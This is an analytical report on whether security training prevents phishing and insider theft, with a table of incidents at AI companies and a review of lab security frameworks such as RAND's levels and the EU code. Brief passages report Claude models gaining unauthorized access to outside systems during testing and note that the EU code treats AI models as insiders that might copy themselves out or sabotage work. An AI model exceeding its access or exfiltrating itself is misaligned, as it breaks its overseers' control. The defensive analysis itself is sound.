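The closest evaluations come from the US Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), Carnegie Mellon University, a hospital, and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. They measure reports, attitudes and rule-breaking, but not how many thefts the training prevented.

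Insider theft is probably too rare for a trial to show whether training reduces it. A simulation in *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Moore, Perl and colleagues, 2016) assumed about one serious incident every three years at an organisation of 1,000 people. At that rate, a trial would need about 210,000 people in each group for a year to have a 90% chance of detecting that training had halved the number of incidents.

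The phishing trials cover staff who are deceived, but they tested how people respond to messages, not how they store or share sensitive files. How staff handle files also affects how easily colleagues can spot a thief. If half a team copies files to personal laptops to work at weekends, the one person who copies them to sell won't stand out.

### Recognising a recruiter

Someone who wants an organisation's secrets can befriend an employee instead of phishing one. *Cleared and Looking for a Job* (2026), an article on ClearanceJobs, a jobs site for people with US security clearances, describes foreign intelligence services using fake consulting firms and job offers to get information from current and former officials. These approaches look much like ordinary networking.

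Most people who receive a suspicious recruitment message don't report it. MITRE's *Economic Espionage* describes a 2020 experiment in which a fake recruiter with ties to a foreign adversary sent three increasingly blatant LinkedIn messages to 300 randomly chosen employees of a company near Washington. No more than 39% of the employees reported them. The share was much lower in a real campaign in March 2022, when a foreign talent programme emailed 57 MITRE employees and three told the security team (MITRE, 2023). Others said they had deleted the email, ignored it or never seen it.

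Practice seems to help. Deanna Caputo, who ran the small phishing trial published in 2014, later tested it with Danley and Ratcliff on 72 MITRE employees (*Employee risk recognition and reporting of malicious elicitations*). All of them read slides about how strangers draw out sensitive information, and a randomly chosen half then practised for five weeks. The practice group received four suspicious emails, four genuine networking emails and, if they had given a mobile number, one suspicious text. Each week the researchers told them which messages they had judged correctly and why.

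The researchers then told both groups that the study was over, and sent them 12 more suspicious messages and five genuine ones over the next 12 months.

| Average over the 12 months | Slides only | Slides and practice |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a suspicious message | 31.0% | 54.7% |
| Reported a genuine message | 8.5% | 18.2% |
| Replied to a suspicious message | 3.9% | 1.3% |

The 24-point gain in reporting is far larger than any effect of training on reporting in the phishing trials. It was still there a year after the training, when 42.9% of the practice group reported the final suspicious email, compared with 17.6% of the others. The difference in replies matters more because recruitment begins with a reply, but there were so few replies that the difference could be due to chance.

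However, the practice group also reported twice as many genuine messages. Caputo and colleagues argue that it still got better at telling the two kinds apart, with a *d′* of 1.39 against 1.02. But they calculated *d′* unusually, multiplying each reporting rate by that kind of message's share of the total. Under their formula, someone who reported every message would score about 1.1, whereas the ordinary *d′* would be zero. A rough calculation applying the ordinary formula to the group averages gives about 1.0 for the practice group and 0.9 for the slides group. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from people being more willing to report any message.

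That may be a good tradeoff. Caputo and colleagues call a false alarm the least serious mistake, and a security analyst can quickly dismiss a harmless LinkedIn invitation. But the trial was small, and its volunteers were recruited partly because they were active networkers. The practice group also spent more time on the subject, so the extra time may have helped as much as the feedback.

### Why colleagues keep quiet

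The argument for training employees to notice insider threats among their colleagues is that software detects only part of what people do. INSA, an industry group for US intelligence and national security, argues that insider-threat programmes depend heavily on alert employees who are willing to report their suspicions.

US government staff with security clearances have to report worrying behaviour by colleagues, and PERSEREC has studied for decades why they seldom do. For *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern*, Wood and Marshall-Mies (2003) interviewed 45 security and other managers at 20 agencies and held focus groups with supervisors and staff. Managers said that most reports came from people reporting themselves, a few came from supervisors, and hardly any came from coworkers.

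They also cite a review of 4,721 routine re-checks of cleared staff. When investigators interviewed coworkers, they learned something relevant in 1% to 3% of cases, compared with 2% to 5% for supervisors and 16% to 29% for ex-spouses. Most cleared staff presumably had nothing to hide, and investigators rarely interviewed ex-spouses, so these figures don't prove that coworkers were withholding information. But in another survey that Wood and Marshall-Mies describe, four-fifths of the public said they would report a colleague who broke security rules, so people seem to overestimate their own willingness to report.

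The focus groups gave several reasons for staying silent. Staff were supposed to report on 13 broad subjects, including debt, drinking and sexual behaviour, and many couldn't see what these had to do with espionage. They feared that reporting would harm a colleague over a passing problem, or that they would suffer for it themselves. They said they would report a real threat without hesitation, and a 1992 survey of 13,432 federal employees gives some support for that. Of those who had seen someone use an official position for personal benefit, 35% reported it, compared with 78% of those who had seen someone take a bribe, though only 23 people had seen a bribe.

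Wood and Marshall-Mies therefore recommended a short list of serious behaviours with examples, confidentiality for people who report, and in-person rather than online training. Their advice follows sensibly from the interviews, but they didn't test it. Sixteen years later, experts interviewed for a PERSEREC study (2019) were still asking for clearer rules and more training based on realistic scenarios.

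Some incidents go unreported even though people noticed them. *Personnel Security Underreporting* (Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2019) took events already recorded in other Defense Department databases and looked for matching reports in the personnel security system. It found none for 66% to 73% of criminal investigations and 91% to 98% of positive drug tests. The matching rules may have missed some reports, but someone in authority already knew about every one of these events. The paper recommends sending such records to the security system automatically, which would do more in these cases than teaching people to recognize warning signs.

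### Can training deter a thief?

A person who has decided to steal already knows it is wrong, so they learn nothing new from a course on the rules. If the course lists the warning signs colleagues should look for, the thief also learns what to hide. Defenders of training reply that it removes the excuse of not knowing the rules, makes people think they are more likely to be caught, and prompts witnesses to speak up.

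A hospital experiment offers some evidence on the first two. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) studied 444 medical staff whom monitoring software had caught opening the records of patients they weren't treating. That night, 219 of them got an email saying that the hospital had identified the access and that it was a privacy violation. The other 225 got no email, and the hospital disciplined nobody until the trial ended. Over seven months in 2018, four people in the warned group (2%) repeated the violation, compared with 90 (40%) in the other group.

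Jiang and colleagues call the trial nonrandomised, although they write that the hospital chose at random whom to warn. Their description of the statistics mentions hospitals' Medicaid costs, which looks like a leftover from another paper. Culbertson works for Protenus, which sells this kind of monitoring. These problems are unlikely to explain the 38-point gap.

The hospital already banned such access, and US hospitals have to train their whole workforce, so most of the 444 presumably knew the rule when they broke it. The email repeated the rule and added that somebody was watching. This suggests that removing excuses does little by itself, while a believable chance of being caught can do a lot. A course can tell staff that the employer logs every download, but this will soon stop deterring them if nobody ever hears from the people who read the logs.

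Of the 326 repeat violations in the unwarned group, 313 involved the same patient as before, so most of these staff were probably checking on someone they knew rather than stealing data. Someone with a buyer for the data has more to gain and may look for a method that the software doesn't record, such as photographing a screen. The trial shows that a warning deters casual rule-breakers, but not whether it would deter a committed thief.

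Wood and Marshall-Mies describe two spies from the 1980s whose cases show how much it can matter whether witnesses report what they see. Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy intelligence analyst, was passing documents to Israel. His supervisor had caught him lying and noticed him requesting more Top Secret papers than the clerk could easily log, but thought he was just a bad employee. Investigators caught him only after a coworker reported seeing him carry a package of Top Secret material out of the building on a Friday afternoon. Colleagues of Jerry Whitworth, a Navy man in a Soviet spy ring, saw him copying a sensitive communications line without permission and knew that he took classified papers home. They assumed he was catching up on work, and nobody reported him.

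Training might have helped in Whitworth's case by telling his colleagues to report anyone who took papers home, whatever the apparent reason. This benefit is plausible, but none of these studies tested it by randomly training some staff to report colleagues and then counting the reports. Famous cases are also a biased sample, because they include spies whom training failed to stop but not people who considered spying and decided against it.

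### Support and fairness at work

The objection that training can't change a thief's mind assumes that the thief has already decided to steal. *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence*, an article that builds on Carnegie Mellon's insider-threat research, argues that most malicious insiders start out loyal and turn against their employer under stress, especially if the employer handles the situation badly. It recommends fair pay, help with personal problems and considerate managers, alongside the usual controls.

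In the original, exploratory research, Moore and colleagues used public records to rate three disgruntled insiders on a scale from −2 to +2. All three felt unsupported by their employer. Two were disengaged from their jobs, but only one was on bad terms with colleagues, which may be one reason coworkers don't suspect such people. Many honest employees also feel unsupported, so without a comparison group of employees who did no harm, three cases can't show that feeling unsupported leads to theft.

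The researchers then surveyed insider-threat professionals at 23 organisations, one at each. They asked how supported and fairly treated staff felt, and how often insiders stole data or sabotaged systems. A one-point rise in support was associated with a fall of about one point in misbehaviour (slope −1.04, interval −2.71 to −0.41). For fairness, the fall was about a third of a point (slope −0.35, interval −0.78 to −0.12). The same person estimated both the treatment of staff and the misbehaviour, so respondents who thought well of their employer could have produced the pattern by rating everything favourably. Frequent theft might also lead an employer to treat its staff with more suspicion. Moore and colleagues say their results can't be generalised to other organisations.

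The simulation doesn't add to the evidence because its result depends on the assumption that attackers come from the pool of disgruntled employees at a fixed rate. Under that assumption, improving staff satisfaction by 50% halves the number of incidents over 20 years.

*Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* nevertheless calls the wider evidence convincing enough for employers to act now, which is too strong a claim for theft. The advice is still reasonable because treating staff well helps to keep them, whether or not it reduces theft. It also suggests training managers instead, since they are the ones who see someone struggling and can do something about it. Jeffrey Carney, a convicted spy whom Wood and Marshall-Mies quote, said from prison that a word to his supervisor "would have been enough to stop the process, at least for a while". He had reasons to spread the blame, but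 a manager who knows how to respond when told of a problem can help the many troubled employees who would never steal anything.

### False accusations and foreign-born staff

Because thieves are rare, even careful witnesses will mostly report innocent people. Suppose an organisation has 2,000 staff, two of whom are stealing. If colleagues report half of the thieves and only 1% of everyone else, the security team receives one correct report and 20 false ones. If training doubled the false reports, as practice did for networking messages at MITRE, the team would receive 40. These mistakes can also do more harm than mistaken reports about emails, which take an analyst a few minutes to check, because an innocent person can lose their job.

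A report should therefore start a quiet check, such as looking at access logs, and should not count as evidence of guilt. *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* advises investigators to look for facts both for and against a suspicion, and advises employers to offer a confidential way to challenge a penalty. It also describes a survey in which insider-threat professionals worried that heavy controls infringe on employees' rights, damage trust and drive away good staff.

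Suspicion is likely to fall more heavily on immigrants. The warning signs in the MITRE trial included links to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and writing mistakes that a proficient English speaker wouldn't make. Those are fair clues about a message from a stranger, but they also fit many immigrant colleagues. In 2014 US prosecutors charged Sherry Chen, a Chinese-born government hydrologist, after an official she had asked for information about dams reported her to security staff. The prosecutors dropped all the charges in 2015, before the trial.

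Nationality is also a poor guide to who will spy. Pollard, Whitworth and Carney were all born in the United States. Suspicion of foreign-born employees can make them easier to recruit, because a foreign government can pressure them through relatives at home, and they need to feel safe telling the security team about it. Many researchers at AI labs were born abroad, which is a strong reason for the labs' training to focus on acts, such as copying restricted files, and leave out where people come from.

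### Keeping whistleblowers out of it

An employee who takes documents to a regulator can look just like one who is leaking them. If the same team handles both, staff may conclude that raising a safety concern will mark them as an insider risk. That fear is realistic. In the 1992 federal survey, half of the employees who had seen serious fraud, waste or abuse reported it, and two-fifths of those who did said they had suffered retaliation or threats of it.

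Legal protection may make people more willing to report misconduct. The share of people who reported such misconduct after seeing it rose from 30% in 1983 to 50% nine years later, and the survey's analysts thought a 1989 law protecting federal whistleblowers might partly explain the rise. Other things also changed over that period, including efforts by some agencies to encourage staff to raise problems.

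Using one channel for both security reports and safety or legal complaints would probably gain the security team little. More than half of the agencies in Wood and Marshall-Mies's interviews had hotlines, mainly for fraud, waste and abuse, and staff rarely if ever used them for security concerns. An employer can run a separate channel for safety and legal complaints, and have someone outside the security team decide whether a disclosure is protected before anyone investigates the person who made it. Security training should also state clearly what staff may tell a regulator, so that colleagues who see a permitted disclosure don't report it as theft.

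## Security incidents at AI companies

Training staff to spot phishing would have done little to prevent most of the known security incidents at AI companies. In the eleven cases below, from 2022 to 2026, the companies have blamed only one break-in on someone deceiving an employee, and that employee worked for a supplier. Most of the others involved insiders, careless mistakes or flaws in software.

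The evidence behind these accounts varies. A jury has convicted one insider, but the claims against two others are allegations, and several accounts rest on the company's own statements.

| Case | Basis | Way in | What it exposed | What stopped or revealed it | Would better-trained staff have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal forum, 2023 | Press report | Not public | Staff discussions of AI designs | Not public | Unknown |
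| Phishing of OpenAI staff, 2024 | OpenAI's statement | Emails with malware attached | Nothing that OpenAI reported | Mail filters | No, except perhaps on personal accounts |
| Mixpanel, an OpenAI supplier, 2025 | Both companies' statements | Phishing by text message | Names and email addresses of OpenAI customers | Mixpanel's security team | Possibly, at Mixpanel |
| Google engineer, 2022–2023 | Jury verdict | His own access | Over 2,000 pages on AI computing | Google's logs, after a long delay | A few weeks sooner at best |
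| xAI engineer, 2025 | Civil claim | His own access | Confidential files (alleged) | xAI's logs | Unlikely |
| Recorder at OpenAI, 2026 | Criminal charge | His own access to the building (alleged) | Possibly executives' conversations | OpenAI staff found the device | Possibly |
| xAI access key, 2025 | Press report | An employee published the key | Use of unreleased models | A company that scans for exposed keys | Probably |
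| DeepSeek database, 2025 | Outside researchers' report | No password on the database | Chat records and secret keys | The same researchers | Unlikely |
| Anthropic's files and code, March 2026 | Press report | A wrong setting and a faulty release | Nearly 3,000 files, and source code | Both were openly accessible | Unlikely |
| Anthropic's business systems, October 2026 | Both sides' statements | Flaws in other companies' software | Salaries, transcripts and messages | Anthropic's monitoring and the intruder's own report | No |
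| Meta's and Mistral's weights, 2023 and 2024 | Press reports and Mistral's statement | People with authorised copies | Model weights | The leakers posted them online | No |

The table leaves out cases in which a lab's own models broke into other organisations' systems, because nobody attacked the lab. Anthropic's Claude models entered the systems of three organisations during testing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing*. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler attributes this to a wrong setting at an outside testing partner.

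### Attempts to deceive staff

In October 2024 OpenAI disclosed that a group it suspected of being based in China had sent spear phishing emails to its employees. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help and attached a file containing malware. OpenAI learned of the campaign from an outside source, contacted the employees and found that its filters had kept the emails out of their work inboxes. The security company Proofpoint had described what looks like the same campaign in May 2024 and reported fewer than ten recipients.

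If the filters had failed, training would probably not have protected the company. If nine people had received emails as convincing as the expert's in the German university experiment, the chance that at least one would fall for them would have been 92%. Training that worked as well as it did at UC San Diego Health would have lowered this to 89%.

Reporting the emails might have done more good. If the nine had reported them at the same rate as the office workers in the ETH Zurich trial, there would have been about an even chance that at least one of them did so within half an hour. The attackers also wrote to personal accounts, which an employer's filters don't cover, and OpenAI's reassurance was only about the work accounts. Staff judgement matters more for personal accounts because the employer has fewer other ways to protect them.

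An attacker stole data from Mixpanel, whose software OpenAI used to analyse how customers used its website. Mixpanel said it had detected a phishing campaign by text message on 8 November 2025. The stolen data included the names, email addresses and approximate locations of people who used OpenAI's services for developers. Mixpanel gave OpenAI a copy of the data on 25 November. OpenAI told customers the next day and stopped using Mixpanel. OpenAI said the attacker had not taken chats, passwords or payment details.

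Training OpenAI's staff could not have prevented the Mixpanel breach, since the attacker never had to contact them. Better training at Mixpanel might have helped. But in a similar attack on Cloudflare, employees gave away their passwords and security keys still stopped the attacker. A lab can require its suppliers to use security keys, and checking that they do is easier than checking how well their staff recognize phishing texts. It can also send suppliers less data.

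### Insiders with their own access

Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, is the only insider in the table whom a jury has convicted. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged in *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* that he had secretly been working for two Chinese technology companies. It said he transferred files from Google's network to his personal account. The files described the chips and data centres that Google uses to train its models. Prosecutors later added charges of economic espionage, and in January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

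According to the indictment, Ding began copying files in May 2022 and continued for about a year. In December 2023 Google noticed a new upload and questioned him. He said he only wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google did not search his older activity until 19 months after the first copy, when it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up.

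The indictment also contains the best argument for training colleagues. While Ding was in China that December, another employee scanned Ding's badge at the office door, making it look as though he was at work. A colleague trained to refuse and report such requests might have alerted Google about three weeks earlier. But Ding had copied most of the files more than six months before that, so an earlier report would have helped catch him but would not have prevented the theft. Software that flagged the copying in 2022 could have limited the loss.

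In August 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li. It alleged that he had copied confidential files to a personal device in July, shortly before resigning to join OpenAI, and had tried to hide this by deleting records. xAI also said that, at a meeting where his lawyer was present, Li admitted in a handwritten document that he had taken the files. This is xAI's account in a civil suit, not a guilty plea. A judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI for competitors, but that early order did not decide whether xAI's claims were true.

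If xAI's account is correct, training on the rules would have made little difference, because someone who deletes the evidence of copying files already knows that copying them is forbidden. Colleagues were also unlikely to notice a file transfer on someone else's laptop. xAI said it found the copying about two and a half weeks later, in a routine review of its security logs. A system that blocked such transfers, or raised an alarm within minutes, would have reduced what was in dispute in court.

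The third and most recent insider case has not yet gone to trial. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, on 9 October 2026, and prosecutors charged him with using a device to intercept conversations. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found a recorder on 30 September behind a television in an executive conference room where people often discussed confidential research and product plans. OpenAI concluded that the recorder had been there for about two days.

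Prosecutors allege that Alfozan had no authority to enter the room. The room had no camera at the time, but other cameras had filmed him near it about half a dozen times that month, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI then added a camera, which allegedly filmed him entering and checking behind the television. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), a summary of the complaint and press coverage, also reports allegations that he had used a workplace software tool to ask where executives and outside partners held their meetings, and that security staff found a second recorder in a bag he had left in another room.

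The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that Alfozan had pleaded not guilty. One of his lawyers said the allegations "appear wholly out of character for him". OpenAI, which dismissed him, said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

He is not charged with spying for a government or stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors have cited his contacts with Saudi officials to argue that he might flee, and CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that they allege a Saudi military official bought plane tickets for his wife and son. But the judge who granted him bail on 24 November said, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026) reports that the defence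 said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft. Prosecutors replied that nobody should assume their investigation was over. They have since asked the court to return him to custody, and the hearing is set for 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

Alert staff may have mattered in this case, but the public account leaves out how the recorder was found. A technician or office worker may have noticed something odd behind the television and reported it, as security training encourages, or the security team may have found it in a routine search. Ordinary employees can see and report hidden hardware, unlike a file transfer. Colleagues would have had more trouble noticing the alleged preparation, because an engineer walking past a conference room in his own office looks normal. A lock on the door or a camera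 in the room would have depended less on anyone's attention, and OpenAI could have stopped the software tool from showing all staff where executives meet.

The table leaves out some people whom AI companies dismissed over confidential information. In the same month, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", and they dispute that charge. One of them told the Associated Press that the company had objected to how they communicated with an outside evaluator, and that talking to the evaluator was part of the job. Counting these dismissals as security incidents would mean accepting the employer's side of the dispute.

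### Mistakes and flawed software

An employee at xAI accidentally published a private access key on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The key let anyone who found it send questions to unreleased xAI models, some of which seemed to be designed for work at Musk's other companies, KrebsOnSecurity reported in May 2025. The key gave no access to the models' weights. GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for exposed keys, warned the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team.

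Training would probably have helped most in this incident. The employee had received a clear warning, and passing it on to the security team could have ended the exposure within hours instead of two months. The training would have needed to teach staff to report mistakes quickly, which lessons on recognising phishing don't cover. Keys that expire after a few days would have limited the damage even if nobody had reacted. They would also have helped that July, when a US government employee, whom xAI's training doesn't reach, published another xAI key.

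In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found that a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, was open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz got in touch. The engineers who set up such databases may need better training, but a yearly course for the whole workforce would not teach them how to secure them. An automatic scan of DeepSeek's own systems could have found the exposed database.

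*What You Can Learn From Anthropic's No Good, Very Bad Week* (Shazhaev, 2026) describes two public mistakes Anthropic made within a week. In March 2026, a wrong setting in its content management system left nearly 3,000 internal files open to the public. Five days later, a routine update to Claude Code, its programming tool, accidentally included the tool's source code. Anthropic attributed the second incident to human error, a diagnosis that often leads to calls for more training. But nobody had deceived the staff, and people who know a procedure well still sometimes skip a step. An automated check that blocks any update containing source code would not depend on staff remembering each step.

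In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral broke into Anthropic's systems. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) links Cathedral to DOGE, the US government's former cost-cutting office. Cathedral said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, HR and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). The agents used flaws in business software that Anthropic had bought from other companies. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, according to *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (Crónica Viva, 2026), which draws on a Washington Post report.

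Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of internal information, but said that source code, model weights and users' conversations with Claude were not affected. Anthropic's monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic blocked the access the same day. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the danger and breaking the rules for outside security testers, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*).

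No employee had to click on anything, so phishing training would not have helped. The decision that mattered came earlier, when someone connected the outside software to Anthropic's systems. Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI company Cognition, called such connections a huge problem for everyone, according to Crónica Viva. Few people at a company decide whether to make these connections, and reviewing each one beforehand would probably help more than general awareness training.

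A break-in like this could still make later phishing harder to resist. Meeting transcripts and chat messages would give an attacker the accurate details that AI-written emails often lack. In Francia and colleagues' survey, such details made people more willing to click and less likely to report. The Mixpanel data were less revealing, but OpenAI warned its customers to expect phishing.

Model weights have also leaked through people who had permission to hold them. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted the weights online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an older model. Training their own staff would not have helped Meta or Mistral, because outsiders already had the weights. Both companies could have prevented these leaks by letting outsiders use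 the models without giving them the weights.

### What the known cases leave out

Public cases are a poor sample of all attacks on AI companies because companies don't always disclose them. In July 2024, the New York Times reported that an intruder had broken into an online forum in 2023 where OpenAI employees discussed new technology. The intruder stole details about the design of the company's AI systems but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff in April 2023 but made no public announcement because no customer data had been stolen. They also did not inform the FBI because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

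That reasoning may have been sensible for one case, but it leaves a gap in the public record. Companies often have to tell customers when personal data leaks, while a theft of research may have no victim outside the company. So the public learned about the email addresses taken from Mixpanel within weeks, but didn't learn about the stolen AI designs for more than a year. How the intruder got into the forum is still not public. If the intruder used a password that an employee had given away, this would be the clearest example of a lab losing research through phishing. If the intruder exploited a software flaw, the case would have nothing to do with training.

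Companies may have missed other thefts. Google found Ding's earlier copying only because he uploaded more files and appeared before investors months later. An engineer who memorises a training method and describes it to a rival leaves no log. The known insider cases therefore probably overrepresent people who copied many files and drew attention to themselves, and the software that caught them may be less reliable than it looks.

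Successful training would leave almost no trace in this record. When an employee reports a phishing message and the security team blocks the sender, there is no breach for newspapers or courts to examine. If a lab has had five public break-ins that began with phishing, its staff might have stopped 95 other attempts or only one, and the public record would look the same. OpenAI's 2024 disclosure is a rare account of a failed attack, and OpenAI credited filters with stopping it.

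Accidental leaks are probably overrepresented in the list because outsiders can find files on the open internet. Insider cases that reach court are also easier to find because prosecutors and companies have to set out their claims in public documents. Phishing and quiet break-ins leave much less for outsiders to see, so the small number of phishing cases is weak evidence that phishing is a small threat to AI labs. The record is more useful for judging individual cases. Where the cause is known, the missing protection was usually a limit on access, an automatic check or a faster alarm.

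## What AI labs' security plans ask of training

Several published plans for securing AI models include staff training but rarely explain how a lab would know that it works. The plans for stopping the most capable attackers add hardly any training. They concentrate on limiting access, copying and network connections, which still protects a lab after an attacker has fooled or recruited someone.

### Five levels of security

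Labs and policymakers often describe AI security on a scale from 1 to 5. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, introduced the scale. It groups attackers by skill and lists what a lab would need to stop each group.

| Security level | Attackers the lab could probably stop | New training at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | An introductory course on passwords, remote work and multifactor login |
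| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | A regular compulsory course for everyone, phishing tests, and lessons on configuration errors for staff who manage weight storage |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Lessons on spotting and reporting an approach or a suspicious colleague, and notice that the lab monitors use of the weights |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | None, apart from instructions on whom to tell about improper access |
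| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | None |

Each level includes the measures below it, so a lab at SL5 would still run the SL2 course. But most of the measures RAND adds at SL4 to stop attacks by states are technical or physical, such as isolated storage, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and more guards. RAND also calls for a security team of about 100 people.

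At SL2, RAND wants the security team to send phishing tests and educate the people who fail them. This embedded training cut clicks by 1.7 percentage points at UC San Diego Health and raised them at the ETH Zurich group's partner company. Protecting the weights doesn't depend on it, though, because SL2 also requires a hardware security key for any contact with the weights or with code that can reach them, so a stolen password would not be enough. Staff have to use the key again if more than about a minute has passed.

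At SL3, RAND advises labs to enforce security rules in software where possible, instead of telling people how to behave. Its examples include disabling links in outside emails and blocking unapproved USB devices. As a warning, it cites the millions of emails meant for the US military's .mil addresses that people sent to Mali's .ml addresses. SL3 also includes phishing training, so a lab that disabled outside links would still give it. The training would then matter mainly for phone calls, text messages and personal accounts, where the lab has less control.

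RAND built the levels mainly on interviews with 32 experts, two of whom specialised in insider threats. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, which include the ordinary course and the phishing tests, but disagreed about which measures matter most. RAND cites no trial of any course on its list. Its report is good evidence that security professionals expect a lab to train its staff, but not of how much the training achieves.

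### Plans for stopping states

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 highly skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. They wrote this first draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with the labs' security staff and wants labs to be able to reach the highest security level by 2028 or 2029.

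The draft by Thiergart and colleagues extends a large NIST catalogue of security controls but adds nothing to the catalogue's awareness and training family. This isn't a judgment against training, because they concentrated on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and they write that a lab would also need most of the controls in existing high-security standards.

The draft's own measures for staff are vetting, monitoring and rules. The lab gives every job one of five sensitivity levels, which set how thoroughly staff are vetted and how closely they are monitored. Two people with the highest clearance must always be present in areas that hold protected information. Staff at the third level and above must report foreign contacts, and those at the fourth and fifth must also give notice of travel. Insider-threat training appears only in a passage that the draft reproduces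 from the NIST catalogue.

Staff who must report foreign contacts still need some training, because they have to know what counts as a contact and whom to tell. This duty may work better than a duty to report colleagues. The security managers whom Wood and Marshall-Mies interviewed got most of their reports from people reporting themselves. But someone whom a foreign state has already recruited won't report the contact, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting may not be enough without government help.

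The draft's last protection for the weights is a physical limit on how much data can leave the computers that hold them, which should prevent a theft even if the other measures fail. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* is similarly broad, proposing a national programme that covers personnel security as well as hardware and software.

No limit of that kind protects ideas. A later RAND report extends the five levels to the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress. These are much harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Fewer other controls would stop their loss, so lessons on recruitment matter more for protecting a lab's ideas than its weights.

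### Company policies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do. In October 2024, Anthropic published 17 planned security measures for more dangerous models, which it called non-binding (Anthropic, 2026). One included plans to "educate employees on insider risk" and encourage reporting, but none was phishing training. Most of the others were technical. For example, anyone seeking access to the model weights would need a hardware security device, a stated reason and a colleague's approval.

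In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 safeguards for those models to exclude sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders. That month it described the ASL-3 security measures as protection against non-state attackers. The standard therefore did not cover an employee working for a foreign government, whom colleagues might learn to spot through insider training.

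Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the new version as requiring protection against insiders and notes that it names RAND's SL4. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Its main chapters cover industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance, and none is a list of security measures. The 2024 list is therefore a plan from an earlier version of the policy and doesn't show what Anthropic's staff learn today.

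Other companies also describe security mainly by its intended result. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation group METR, covers twelve companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. It describes one element, model weight security, as measures to keep unauthorised people away from the weights. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework bases its security targets on RAND's levels. A lab that adopts RAND's SL2 as a target takes on a compulsory course and phishing tests, even if its own policy doesn't mention them.

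### What the law requires

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI includes training on insider threats but not on phishing. Developers of the most advanced models can follow one part of it, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, to comply with the AI Act. The independent experts who led the drafting expected the chapter to apply to 5 to 15 companies. The only measure the chapter lists specifically against social engineering is email filtering. It also calls for multifactor login, but not for security keys. A company could follow the chapter and still use login codes that an attacker can capture with a fake login page.

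The code lists background checks and "training on recognising and reporting insider threats" as protections against insiders. It also counts AI models as possible insiders, since a model might copy itself out of the company or sabotage the company's work. The research on reporting insiders concerns human colleagues, so it offers little guidance on teaching staff to notice a misbehaving model.

The code's objective is awareness of insider threats, to be achieved through "the provision of training". This comes close to treating training as proof that staff are aware, since a company could meet the objective by running a course even if nobody learned anything. Elsewhere, the code calls for periodic integrity tests of staff, which might show whether an employee would break the rules when tempted, but not whether colleagues would notice and report it.

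The NIST catalogue behind the SL5 draft has a similar weakness, because one of its training controls is to keep a record of each person's training. Auditors can easily check these records, but at UC San Diego Health, staff who were overdue for the yearly course clicked on simulated phishing links no more often than those who had just finished it. RAND makes a better suggestion for SL3, which is that the security team stage attacks to see whether employees report them.

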